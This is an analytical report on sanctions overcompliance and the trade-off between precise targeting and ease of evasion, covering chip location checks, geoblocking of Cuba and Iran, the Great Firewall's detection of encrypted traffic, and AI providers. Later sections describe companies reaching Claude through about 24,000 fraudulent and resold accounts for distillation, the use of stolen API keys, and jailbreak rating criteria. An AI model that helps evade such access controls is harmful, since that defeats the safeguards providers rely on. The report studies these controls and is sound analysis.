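One method of checking a chip's location measures how quickly the chip answers a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would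 take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply to a location check is much less informative than a fast one, because congestion or an indirect route can delay it. If a chip in Malaysia takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the check shows only that it is within 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes Shenzhen. That fails to confirm the chip's location, but it does not show that anyone moved it. A chip may not reply at all because it is under repair, or because its owner keeps it off the internet for security. The registered address could also be out of date after a lawful move. Even a fast reply may not identify the country, since the area within 200 kilometres of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

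The share of flagged chips that were actually diverted depends on how common diversion is. Suppose an exporter has sold 100,000 chips, and a check flags every diverted chip and 0.5% of the others. If buyers diverted 1,000 chips, the check flags those and 495 lawful ones, so 67% of the flagged chips were diverted. If buyers diverted only 100, the check still flags about 500 lawful chips, and the share falls to 17%. Repeated checks produce more errors. A lawful chip with a 0.5% chance of failing the check each month has about a 6% chance of failing at least once in a year, if the failures are independent. Often they would not be, because one faulty router could make every chip in a building fail at the same time.

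A location check might allow regulators to drop some licence requirements that depend only on the country. A Malaysian university could receive its chips immediately and prove each month that they were still on campus. But the check shows only where the chip is, so it would not detect a company in Shenzhen renting a chip in Malaysia. The November rule's data centre requirement would still need ownership checks.

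The harm a false alarm does to a lawful owner depends on the response. If the seller calls and asks for a photograph of the serial number, the owner may lose an hour. If the agency holds up the owner's next order, that could delay an expansion by months. The harm would be greatest if chips shut down automatically after a failed check. Large AI training jobs run on many chips in sync, so losing a few can stop the whole job until somebody replaces them. A hospital that relied on one server to read scans would lose the service immediately and have to prove where its chips were before it could use them again.

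## Why do companies block more than the law requires?

A company that serves a prohibited customer can face a large penalty, but one that refuses a lawful customer usually loses only that customer's business. A company may therefore lose less money by turning away thousands of lawful customers than by serving a single prohibited one. Sanctions have put companies in this position for decades, and companies have tended to respond by turning away lawful customers, including Iranians, Cubans and small foreign banks.

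### When refusing everyone is cheaper

Suppose a company would earn $200 from each customer in a group, such as the residents of one country, and can't tell which of them the law prohibits. Serving a prohibited customer would cost it $500,000 in penalties. If *p* is the share of prohibited customers in the group, each customer brings an expected penalty of *p* × $500,000, so the company serves the group only if

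profit per customer > *p* × penalty.

The company therefore refuses any group in which more than 1 in 2,500 customers may be prohibited (200/500,000 = 1/2,500). Just above that threshold, it turns away about 2,500 lawful customers for each prohibited one, a precision of 0.04%.

This rule assumes that the government catches every violation. If it caught only one in ten, the company would serve the group until 1 in 250 customers were prohibited. A company that could not survive a $500,000 penalty would refuse the group at a lower share of prohibited customers than the rule predicts. The rule also leaves out what the service is worth to the customer. A programmer who would lose $10,000 of work without it still counts for only $200 in the company's calculation.

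The company can also pay to find out who its customers are. Suppose a $50 check correctly identifies every prohibited customer, and 1 in 1,000 people in the group are prohibited. The table shows the company's expected gain or loss per customer.

| Profit per customer | Serve without checking | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | −$495 | −$45 | Refuse |
| $200 | −$300 | $150 | Check |
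| $20,000 | $19,500 | $19,930 | Check |

The $5 customers lose access even though they are no more likely to be prohibited than the others. Customers with free accounts are even worse off, because even a very small expected penalty may exceed what the company earns from them.

Many of the costs of checking are also fixed. A legal opinion that costs $100,000 adds $10 per customer if the company has 10,000 customers in a country, but $1,000 if it has 100. Small countries are therefore more likely to lose service than large ones, and a small company may refuse customers whom a larger competitor would accept.

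### Vague rules can have either effect

Companies often don't know exactly what the law prohibits. Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985) showed that this uncertainty can make companies either too cautious or not cautious enough.

In their model, a company chooses how much risk to take, *x*. More risk brings it more profit but imposes a cost *L*(*x*) on other people. The company must choose before it knows where a court will draw the line. *F*(*x*) is the chance that the court finds it liable, in which case it pays the whole cost. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's expected gain from taking slightly more risk is

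[1 − *F*(*x*)]*L*′(*x*) − *F*′(*x*)*L*(*x*),

where *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which the cost and the chance of liability rise with risk. The first term reflects the company's chance of escaping liability, which encourages it to take more risk. The second reflects the greater chance of having to pay at all, which discourages it. If the second is larger, the company is more cautious than would be best for society.

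For example, suppose the cost to others is $500,000 and the chance of liability is 20%. Taking slightly more risk would bring the company another $10,000 in profit and cost others another $10,000. If it raised the chance of liability by three percentage points, the expected penalty would rise by about $17,000, so the company would do better to take less risk. If it raised the chance by only one point, the expected penalty would rise by about $7,000, so the company would take the extra risk.

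Uncertainty about the rules causes companies to overcomply when a little more caution greatly reduces the chance of a large penalty. When the rules are so vague that caution hardly changes the odds of a penalty, companies may take too many risks. In Calfee and Craswell's model, uncertainty never causes overcompliance if penalties start at zero at the legal limit and rise only with the extra harm caused by exceeding it.

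### Banks that report too much

Banks face a similar choice when deciding whether to report a transaction as suspicious. American regulators can fine a bank for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how a bank responds as the fine rises.

The bank in the model can monitor transactions for a warning sign that is right more often than not. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report. If fines are very low, the bank doesn't monitor. If they are moderate, it reports the transactions that show the warning sign. If they are very high, it reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing.

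Suppose 1% of transactions are money laundering and the warning sign is right 90% of the time. Then about 8.3% of transactions with the sign are money laundering, compared with 0.11% of those without it. Suppose also that a report costs the bank $20 and that investigators would catch 10% of the money laundering it failed to report. Ignoring monitoring costs, the bank would benefit from reporting transactions with the sign if the fine were above $2,400, and from reporting the rest as well if it were above about $178,000.

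Takáts found a similar pattern in American data. Fines from FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and other deposit-takers increased their filings by about 20,000 reports a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet money laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. This does not prove that excessive reporting caused the decline, because much else about law enforcement changed after the attacks of September 2001.

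Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This fits Takáts's model, in which stricter enforcement improves reporting up to a point. An unnecessary report also harms a customer less than a refusal, although both are likely when the law penalises companies only for being too lenient.

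### Technology companies and Iran

US sanctions generally prohibit American companies from doing business with Iran or anyone in it. Standing permissions called general licences allow some services for personal communication, and the sanctions do not generally prohibit business with Iranians who live elsewhere.

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, tried to restrict only what it thought the law covered. In 2019, for users in sanctioned countries, it limited access to private repositories, whose code only chosen people can see, but kept public repositories open. In *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions*, GitHub said it had based the restrictions on where it understood users to be located or resident, not on their nationality. It also offered an appeal form.

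Even so, EFF reported in early 2020 that GitHub had closed the account of a computer science professor at a Canadian university. It also described cases at other companies, which went beyond the law to different degrees:

| What the company did | Did US sanctions require it? |
|---|---|
| An Apple employee refused to sell a laptop to a customer overheard speaking Persian, 2012 | No, according to the State Department, if the customer meant to use it in the United States |
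| Airbnb removed an Iranian resident of Switzerland, 2013 | Probably not, and Airbnb reversed the decision |
| GitHub restricted private repositories in Iran, 2019 | GitHub believed so, and later obtained a licence to restore access |
| GitHub closed the Canadian professor's account | Probably not, if the professor lived in Canada |
| Instagram removed accounts affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, 2020 | Yes |
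| Instagram removed accounts that condemned the Guards, 2020 | No |

Instagram also removed accounts that praised the Guards without belonging to them. EFF thought the law did not require this but noted that some experts disagreed. GoFundMe, a fundraising site, suspended two Canadian campaigns to fund a memorial service for the victims of Flight PS752, an airliner that an Iranian missile had brought down. These cases became known because somebody complained, so they can't show how often companies made such mistakes.

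Cloud providers refused Iranians more broadly. In *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran*, a January 2021 interview with the Center for Human Rights in Iran, the digital rights researcher Amir Rashidi said that Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean still refused to serve Iranian customers. He called this overcompliance, but he also wanted the US government to say explicitly that its permissions covered cloud services, so the companies may have been genuinely unsure what the law allowed.

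Overcompliance can help the government that sanctions target. Rashidi warned that Iranians without access to foreign cloud services must host their websites and files on domestic servers, which the authorities can monitor. As more services move onto those servers, the government can also cut off the global internet with less damage to its own economy.

Companies can also keep refusing service after sanctions end. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017, but according to Access Now's *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023), people there still had difficulty using app stores, and paid apps and services remained largely unavailable. The refusal rule is one possible explanation, since to resume service a company would have to pay for a new legal review and find a way to take payments, perhaps for only a few customers.

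### How many websites block Cuba?

In *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (2024), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured how many popular websites refuse visitors from Cuba, which has been under a US embargo since the 1960s. They started with 10,093 domains, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most popular, and kept the 6,396 they could reach from rented servers in the United States and Britain. In May 2023 they tried to reach these sites from a home connection in Cuba.

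The team had to distinguish blocks by the websites from censorship by the Cuban government. When a connection failed, the team traced how far the messages had travelled. It counted a domain as censored if the messages stopped at the exchange that carries Cuba's international traffic, and found 14 such domains. When a site returned a page, the team looked for error codes for denied access and for messages such as "Not available in your area".

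The researchers counted 546 domains as blocking Cuba, or 8.5% of those they could reach from the control servers. For 347 of these, the evidence was a "403 Forbidden" response, which websites also send to suspected bots. Bot filters are usually more likely to block servers than home connections, but these sites had responded normally to the control servers, so the visitor's location is the more likely reason for the 403s. But all the Cuban tests came from one connection, and if its address had a bad reputation, the count could be too high.

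The total is far above the 66 sites that McDonald and colleagues found blocking Cuba in 2018, but that doesn't show that blocking increased. The 2018 study looked only for block pages from CDNs and similar services, while the later one also counted failed connections and block pages that the sites wrote themselves.

Not all of the 546 domains were overcomplying. Only 167 (31%) mentioned embargo compliance on their websites, and others may have blocked Cuba because of copyright, fraud or attacks. A bank also has more legal reason to refuse Cubans than a news site does. The clearest evidence of overcompliance is that 44% of the blocking domains in categories such as technology, business and education offered a free version, which US rules generally allow Cubans to use.

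In *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States*, three of the researchers describe bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers that requires no account. They could think of no circumstance in which sanctions should apply to it, but it was inaccessible from Cuba. The polling company Gallup also blocked Cubans from its free articles, including one about American attitudes to relations with Cuba.

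The researchers found no case in which the US authorities had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. Under the refusal rule, companies might still refuse to serve users there. If a free user brings in 10 cents a year and the company fears a $500,000 penalty, even a 1 in 5 million chance of that penalty leaves no expected profit from the user.

Blocking a whole country also saves a company from having to work out which users and services the law allows. Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi point out that Cuba's leader, Miguel Díaz-Canel, could probably hold a free email account lawfully, but the company would break the law if it sold him a paid upgrade. The US permission for online courses covers only teaching at undergraduate level or below, so a company would have to decide whether a course taken by both undergraduates and graduates qualified.

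About 88% of the domains that blocked Cuban visitors did not tell them why, although the paper's breakdown of the block pages implies a figure nearer 86%. Some sites explained their sanctions policy only on pages that Cubans couldn't open. Visitors may therefore blame a bad connection or their own government, and companies are less likely to hear from people they have blocked by mistake.

The researchers also surveyed ten people in Cuba, reached through personal and charity contacts. Nine used tools such as VPNs to get around the blocks, and seven knew of no local alternative to the services they had lost. Half were software developers or network administrators, so most Cubans are probably less able to evade the blocks. One respondent complained that the tools slowed daily life and made internet access more expensive.

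### When banks drop other banks

Most banks don't hold accounts with every foreign bank their customers want to pay, so they rely on correspondent banks, usually large international ones, which hold deposits for them and pass payments across borders. If a correspondent ends the relationship, all the smaller bank's customers may have trouble sending money abroad or receiving it, including those nobody suspects of wrongdoing. Cutting off a whole group to avoid legal risk or the cost of compliance checks is called de-risking.

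One fine did much to encourage companies to block more than the law requires. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions on Sudan, Cuba and Iran. It had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs, and the previous largest fine, against HSBC for money laundering, was $1.9 billion. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) describes how large banks responded by reconsidering relationships that had never earned them much and now looked risky.

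The researchers surveyed 91 banks in 28 countries, mostly in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, about why correspondent banks had withdrawn. The main reasons were that the business no longer justified the cost of extra checks (37%) and that enforcement against money laundering and terrorist financing had become stricter (32%). Only 3% cited lower customer demand. These were the smaller banks' explanations for other banks' decisions, but they closely match the refusal rule.

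To measure the effect on trade, Borchert and colleagues studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They identified towns where at least one bank with a local branch had lost a correspondent, and compared exporters there with similar firms, in the same country and industry, in towns where no bank had yet lost one. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms.

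| Effect on firms in affected towns | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of exporting, in the year of the loss | 3.8 percentage points lower |
| Chance of exporting, after four years | 35.2 percentage points lower |
| Export revenue, after two years | 53.2% lower |
| Number of employees, after four years | 11.8% lower |

Firms made up some of the loss by selling more at home, but their total sales still fell. In the version of the study due to appear in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues report that small and medium-sized firms suffered most and that some firms shut down.

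These effects are very large, given that a firm counted as affected even if its own bank had kept all its correspondents. On average, though, about 60% of the branches in an affected town had lost a correspondent, which helps explain the size. The researchers found the same general pattern when they instead linked firms to their own main banks. With one of their two statistical methods, they also found small differences between the groups before the correspondents withdrew, so some of the estimated effect may have another cause.

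The estimates also cover every lost relationship, including any that correspondent banks ended because the other bank really was laundering money, which would not be overcompliance. But it is hard to see why thousands of ordinary exporters should lose foreign sales because their bank laundered money.

In a 2023 strategy quoted by Ablove and colleagues, the US Treasury acknowledged that de-risking also hampers the flow of development funding and "humanitarian and disaster relief". The Treasury helps administer the sanctions, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem, but its statement does not show how much aid money banks delayed or refused.

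Aid payments are especially vulnerable because they may have to pass through several banks. If a charity's bank, a correspondent bank and the recipient's bank each independently refused 20% of such payments, only about 51% would get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Bank refusals can also stop customers from buying software that a company is licensed to sell. Rashidi noted that even after GitHub obtained its licence, Iranians might struggle to pay for the service because banks were reluctant to handle lawful transactions.

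### What companies and governments say

GitHub defended itself by saying that complying with sanctions was "the obligation of any company doing business in the US" and not a judgement about the users. It pointed out that the rules were written for traditional goods and services and raised new questions for digital ones. According to Rashidi, technology companies say privately that they cannot afford the legal teams needed to apply for a licence. Some of the people they block accept such explanations. Gabriel Guerra Bianchi, a Havana artist who lost access to the digital art marketplace OpenSea, told TIME that the company had not acted in bad faith.

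Clearer rules could help companies as well as their users. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), legal uncertainty harms firms when larger violations are more likely to bring enforcement.

The Cuban government censored some sites, but the Cuba study found 39 times as many domains that were blocking Cubans. American officials have sometimes denied that sanctions cause the problem. A spokesman for Senator Marco Rubio told TIME that the sanctions did not apply to telecommunications and that the Cuban government was responsible for blocking access, which the study shows is at best half true.

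More often, the government has tried to clarify what it allows. After Amazon Web Services and Slack withdrew support in Russia following the 2022 sanctions, the US Treasury issued a clarification stressing its commitment to the flow of information. In May 2024 it published guidance on Cuba that listed video conferencing and online learning among the services that could qualify as free and widely available. It also said companies could reasonably rely on what customers told them in the ordinary course of business, which should make checks cheaper. The Cuba study's measurements predate the guidance by a year, so they can't show whether it worked.

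Clearer sanctions rules may not stop companies from blocking more than they have to, because a later government can withdraw a permission. A company that separates free users from paying ones might then have to redesign its system, which a company that blocks everyone would avoid. Clearer rules also would not keep companies that leave a country for other reasons. Access Now notes that many technology companies left Russia to show solidarity with Ukraine.

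A government might also welcome some overcompliance, since broad sanctions are partly meant to pressure a country's leaders by making life harder for its people. But that argument fits poorly with US policy on information. Ablove and colleagues report that the government spent more than $47 million over three financial years on broadcasting to Cuba, while American companies blocked Cubans from news and educational sites that the law allowed them to read.

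### Would AI providers behave in the same way?

Providers of AI models often face similar incentives. The 2024 proposal for identity checks on cloud customers would have allowed penalties of at least $250,000 for a violation. If an ordinary subscriber brings in $50 of profit a year, a provider facing that penalty would do better to refuse any group in which more than 1 in 5,000 people may be prohibited. Large customers bring in enough profit to justify individual checks, so students, small businesses and people with free accounts would probably lose access first.

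The June 2026 order against Anthropic is an extreme example of the refusal rule. Anthropic said it had no way to check users' nationality, and a company that cannot check must either accept the risk or refuse the whole group. Foreign nationals made up a large share of the users, so the risk was far above any plausible threshold.

Unlike the websites that block Cuba, AI providers can see what customers ask for. If a rule prohibits help with a particular task, such as making a weapon, a provider can use a classifier to refuse individual requests and keep the customer. This costs much less than investigating every customer, although classifiers make mistakes. Seeing the requests helps much less if a rule depends on who the customer is or who owns the customer's company. Overcompliance is therefore likely to be worse under rules about nationality or ownership than under rules about particular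 uses.

Shortages of chips could also make overcompliance worse. A website can usually serve another visitor at almost no cost, so it gives up a little revenue when it refuses one. An AI provider whose chips are fully occupied loses almost nothing by refusing a customer, because it can sell the same computing time to somebody else. Competition may reduce overcompliance, because a provider that wants to gain market share will value new customers at more than the immediate profit they bring, especially if those customers could switch to a rival or run a downloadable model themselves.

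AI companies sometimes refuse customers for reasons that have little to do with legal risk. For example, Anthropic had its own security and commercial reasons for its 2025 ban on companies controlled from China, so lower penalties or clearer laws would probably not change the ban.

Business customers can also overcomply. Goldman Sachs read its contract with Anthropic strictly and withdrew Claude from its Hong Kong bankers. A bank that does this gives up a useful tool but avoids a dispute with a supplier it depends on elsewhere. Anthropic might never have cut off the Hong Kong bankers itself, so a count of the accounts it refused or closed would not include them.

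## Does more precise targeting make a control easier to evade?

Apart from legal risk, enforcers argue that broad controls are needed because narrow ones are too easy to escape. A pirate can replace a blocked domain name within minutes, and a banned customer can open another account with a new email address. Escaping a block on a range of IP addresses or a whole country takes more work, because the target needs servers or a business presence somewhere else. But these broader blocks also affect lawful users who share the addresses or the country, while nobody else depends on the pirate's domain name. If the enforcers are right, a control cannot be both precise and hard to evade.

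More precise targeting sometimes makes a control easier to evade, depending on how the enforcer achieves that precision and what the target must replace to get past the control.

### A model of the trade-off

Suppose an operator gives every customer a risk score, based on clues such as payment method, location and pattern of use. Lawful customers' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Targets' scores follow the same curve with a mean of 2. The operator blocks everyone who scores above a cut-off *c*. If *s* is the distance between the two means and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

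share of targets caught = Φ(*s* − *c*)

false positive rate = Φ(−*c*).

| Situation | Distance between means | Cut-off | Targets caught | Lawful customers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Operator raises the cut-off | 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| Targets disguise themselves by one unit | 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Operator lowers the cut-off in response | 1 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
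| Operator has better evidence | 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |

Raising the cut-off spares most lawful customers but lets half the targets through, a trade-off that enforcers complain about. The trade-off is worse when targets disguise themselves, because the operator must then block half of all lawful customers to catch 84% of the disguised targets. Anthropic made a similar choice when it widened the safety margin on Claude Fable 5.

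Better evidence lets an operator catch more targets while blocking fewer lawful customers. It also helps when targets disguise themselves. If targets move one unit closer to lawful customers, an operator with better evidence can still catch 84% of them by blocking 16% of lawful customers, the same rates as the original system had before anyone tried to hide.

The model leaves out how much a target would have to spend to disguise itself. Moving one unit might cost $10 or $10 million, and evidence that separates the groups well today is worth little if targets can cheaply fake it. When targets are rare, most blocked customers can be lawful even if the evidence is good. With 100 targets among 1,000,000 customers, the operator with better evidence would block about 22,700 lawful customers and 84 targets. For half of those blocked to be targets, the two groups' means would have to be about 4.8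 units apart.

### China's filter on encrypted traffic

China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, has used both precise and blunt methods against the same targets. Tools such as Shadowsocks let people in China reach blocked websites through a proxy, a server abroad that relays their traffic. These tools encrypt every byte they send, so a connection contains no label that a filter could recognise.

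The firewall's more precise method was to send test messages to a suspicious server and block it if the replies showed it was a proxy. Developers of proxy tools changed how their servers replied, and from September 2020 the tools largely escaped blocking. In November 2021 the firewall began to block traffic like theirs without testing the server first. Wu, Sippe and colleagues suggest in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* that the developers' success against the tests was part of the reason.

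The researchers worked out the new rules by sending specially made data between rented servers in China and the United States and recording what triggered a block. The filter examines the first data the user's computer sends. It allows the connection if that data begins like common web traffic, contains enough readable text, or has clearly unequal numbers of ones and zeros. The last test helps because encrypted data has about as many ones as zeros. The filter treats every other connection as a possible proxy.

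The team estimated the harm to lawful users by applying these rules to a copy of the traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder, without blocking anything. Between July and September 2022, the rules flagged 9.7 million of 1.7 billion connections, or about 0.6%. The team expected almost no proxy traffic on the campus. Some opening bytes also recurred among the flagged connections far more often than they would in random data, which suggests that the connections with those bytes came from ordinary software.

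The 0.6% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the rules' false positive rate on an American campus, but nobody has measured the rate in China, where people may use different software. The rules seem accurate, because when the researchers sent almost 443,000 of the flagged openings through the real firewall, it blocked all but one.

The firewall did much less damage than the 0.6% figure suggests, because it applied the filter narrowly. In a scan of 5.5 million foreign addresses, 98% were unaffected, and the rest belonged mainly to data centres where people can rent servers to run proxies. Even there, the firewall blocked only about 26% of the connections that matched its rules, apparently at random.

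Concentrating on data centres raises precision because proxies are more common there than elsewhere. Random selection spares proxy users and lawful users in the same proportion, so it reduces the number of mistakes without making each block more likely to be right. It also does little for lawful software that connects often. A program whose traffic happens to look encrypted has a 26% chance of being blocked each time it connects, but a 95% chance of being blocked at least once in ten connections. Each block lasts three minutes.

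Wu and colleagues shared their findings with the developers of several tools, who began changing their software in January 2022 so that its traffic qualified for an exemption. The changes reportedly still worked in February 2023, when the team confirmed that the firewall's rules had not changed. The filter therefore worked against the best-maintained tools for only about two months, but it could have blocked lawful traffic that looked encrypted for at least 15 months. People with old versions of the tools presumably stayed blocked.

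The filter was imprecise, but it was easy to evade because a few developers built the workaround once and millions of users only had to update their software. Evasion can take very little effort per person when one person's solution works for everyone.

### Better evidence about rare targets

In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks*, Wails, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) tested whether a censor could identify circumvention tools more accurately. They recorded more than 60 million connections on a university's wireless network, including some they made themselves with tools for reaching Tor, an anonymity network.

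An existing method caught 98% of connections from one of these tools, obfs4, and wrongly flagged 3% of other connections. Its precision, the share of flagged connections that really came from obfs4, would be 97% if half of all connections came from obfs4, but only 3% if about 1 in 1,000 did. Earlier tests used equal numbers of obfs4 and ordinary connections, which made the method look far more useful than it would be on a real network. The method also wrongly flagged unusual lawful software more often than average, with a false positive rate of 13% for the least common types of service.

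The team then tuned the detector by hand to recognise particular features of obfs4. The new version stayed precise even when obfs4 traffic was roughly 1,000 times rarer, although it caught only 47% of that traffic. After the team made a small change to obfs4, the detector caught none of it. This is good evidence for the enforcers' claim, because the features that made the detector precise were also easy to change.

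The escape might not last, because a censor who obtained samples of the altered version could train a new detector on them. A deep-learning detector trained this way caught practically all of the altered version's traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.07%. Even at that rate, if about 1 in 1,000 connections came from the tool, the censor would block roughly two lawful connections for every three from the tool.

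Judging servers instead of single connections worked much better. People tend to use the same proxy repeatedly, so a censor can wait until it has seen many connections to a server and then check what share of them look suspicious. If the detector catches a share *d* of proxy connections and wrongly flags a share *f* of lawful ones, the number of connections the censor needs to see is at least

ln(4/α²) / (*d* − *f*)²,

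where α is the chance of error that the censor will accept for each server. With *d* at 96%, *f* at 0.05% and α at one in a million, 32 connections are enough.

The test covered about 411,000 servers. False positives disappeared once the censor waited for up to 38 connections per server, and the method still found all 15 of the researchers' own proxies. Fifteen is a small sample, and a method that finds only 82% of proxies would still find all 15 about 5% of the time.

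In the score model, pooling evidence helps an operator separate disguised targets from lawful customers. Averaging *n* independent scores divides their random spread by √*n*, so nine observations triple the effective distance between the two groups. If the groups are one unit apart, an operator that sees each customer once must block half of the lawful customers to catch 84% of the targets. If it sees each customer nine times, it can catch the same share while blocking 2.3% of the lawful customers.

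But the observations may not be independent. A rare but lawful program may look suspicious every time it connects, so more data would only make the censor more confident in the same mistake. The method also needs a target that stays in one place. A proxy that moves before the censor has seen 32 connections may avoid detection. Snowflake, another tool for reaching Tor, uses volunteers' web browsers as short-lived proxies, which makes this kind of detection difficult.

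### Fraudulent accounts

AI providers have had similar trouble with targets that keep moving. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of them.

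The companies had already got past Anthropic's ban on customers in China by using commercial services that resell access through large networks of accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Banning a single account affects few other people, but it is cheap to get around. If each of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts cost $10 to set up, the total would be $240,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic had stopped the accounts after 67 exchanges each, instead of the average of about 670, the companies would have needed ten times as many accounts, at 15 cents per exchange. Faster detection can therefore make evasion more expensive without a broader ban, as long as the provider does not act on weaker evidence to get that speed.

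Anthropic found the campaigns by combining evidence from many accounts. A single request to act as a data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at the same times. An ordinary customer is unlikely to match this pattern, although a university class doing the same exercise on accounts the school paid for might come close.

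Anthropic gave no false positive rate for this kind of detection. It also competes with the companies it accused, and its attribution relies on internal data. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

Evasion can also cause collateral harm when attackers use someone else's identity. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a political hacker who used stolen API keys in a campaign against several victims. If a provider closes the account that a stolen key belongs to, the rightful owner loses access too. Cancelling only the key would do less harm, but the owner's software would still stop working until someone replaced the key.

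### Resold access and the people who depend on it

Resellers make evasion possible for people who could not organise it themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* reports on an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found access to Claude on sale in China for as little as a tenth of the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use stolen credentials, substitute other models and sell customers' data. Someone in a blocked country may therefore pay less than a lawful customer elsewhere.

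Criminals use resellers too. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post warning of a rise in AI-assisted attacks. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) quotes the NCSC as linking the attackers' lower costs to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Shutting down every reseller might therefore push many attackers to open models without stopping their attacks.

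Many customers of unofficial services are researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, mostly from institutions in restricted places such as China. In the study's initial sample of papers from two 2024 conferences, 21 of the 92 projects that used a model API (23%) relied on an unofficial service. Some of these researchers may have wanted a lower price more than a way around a country block.

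The services often gave poor results. When the team asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash questions from a medical exam, it answered about 84% correctly through Google's own API, but about 37% through each of the three unofficial services tested. The team also tested the identity of the models behind 24 of the services' offerings, and 11 failed. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence, but not proof, that some resellers were supplying a different model.

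Blocking a country can therefore leave lawful users with unreliable access instead of none. A large AI company can test what it buys and switch suppliers, but a doctoral student may not realise that the model is wrong until after publishing the results. Other researchers may waste time trying to reproduce them.

Evasion also makes a broad control less precise over time. Suppose a provider blocks a country in which 1,000 of 1,000,000 would-be users are targets, so precision is 0.1%. If 90% of the targets but only 10% of lawful users find a way around the block, the block stops 100 targets and 899,100 lawful users. Precision falls to about 0.01%, although the provider still keeps out about 90% of the people it originally blocked.

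Pirates can use the same advantage against address blocks. They can quickly move to new addresses, and viewers can use VPNs, according to a European Union discussion paper summarised by OONI. Lawful websites left at the old address may stay blocked for months, as under Italy's Piracy Shield. LaLiga and Telefónica responded to VPN use in Spain by seeking more controls, and in February 2026 they reportedly obtained court orders requiring NordVPN and Proton VPN to block 16 websites for users there.

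The number of people a control blocks is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to evade. The easiest way around it matters more, and targets usually have more reason than lawful users to look for it.

### When narrow controls hold

A narrow control can work well when the target cannot easily replace what it loses. If a Tor proxy stays at one address for months, blocking that address affects few other people but can seriously disrupt the proxy's users. The operator must find another server and tell users its address without also telling the censor. Wails and colleagues conclude that tools which depend on a fixed set of proxies are vulnerable for this reason.

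Advanced chips are much harder to replace. Setting up a new company may cost a few hundred dollars, but training one of the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips. A seller can investigate an unknown company that orders 30,000 chips without delaying a university that orders eight. The November 2026 rule on data centres takes a similar approach, although its total processing performance (TPP) threshold is low enough to cover much ordinary business.

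Restrictions on chips might also limit the copying of AI models. Anthropic argues that its findings strengthen the case for export controls, because companies need advanced chips to use Claude's answers on a large scale. But Anthropic already supported those controls, and its findings also reveal a weakness in them, since a company that can copy some of Claude's abilities may need fewer chips to build a competitive model.

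The allegations against Megaspeed suggest that chip controls can also be evaded, even though chips are scarce. But large-scale evasion involves shipments and premises that investigators can examine. A network of fraudulent accounts leaves much less physical evidence and is easier to rebuild.

Skill can also be scarce, but it is a less dependable barrier than hardware. Experts may need months to find a jailbreak that unlocks many of a model's dangerous abilities, but once they publish it, others can copy it for free. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating jailbreaks and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of the system's four criteria are how much work an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily other people can obtain the technique. A provider using this system could respond less drastically to a difficult, little-known jailbreak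 than to one that anybody can paste into a chat window.

### How open models change the benefits

The other two criteria are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with and how much it adds to what the attacker could do with existing tools, including weaker AI models. The comparison with existing tools matters for any control on access to AI, because blocking a target from one model prevents only the harm that the target could not have done with the next best option.

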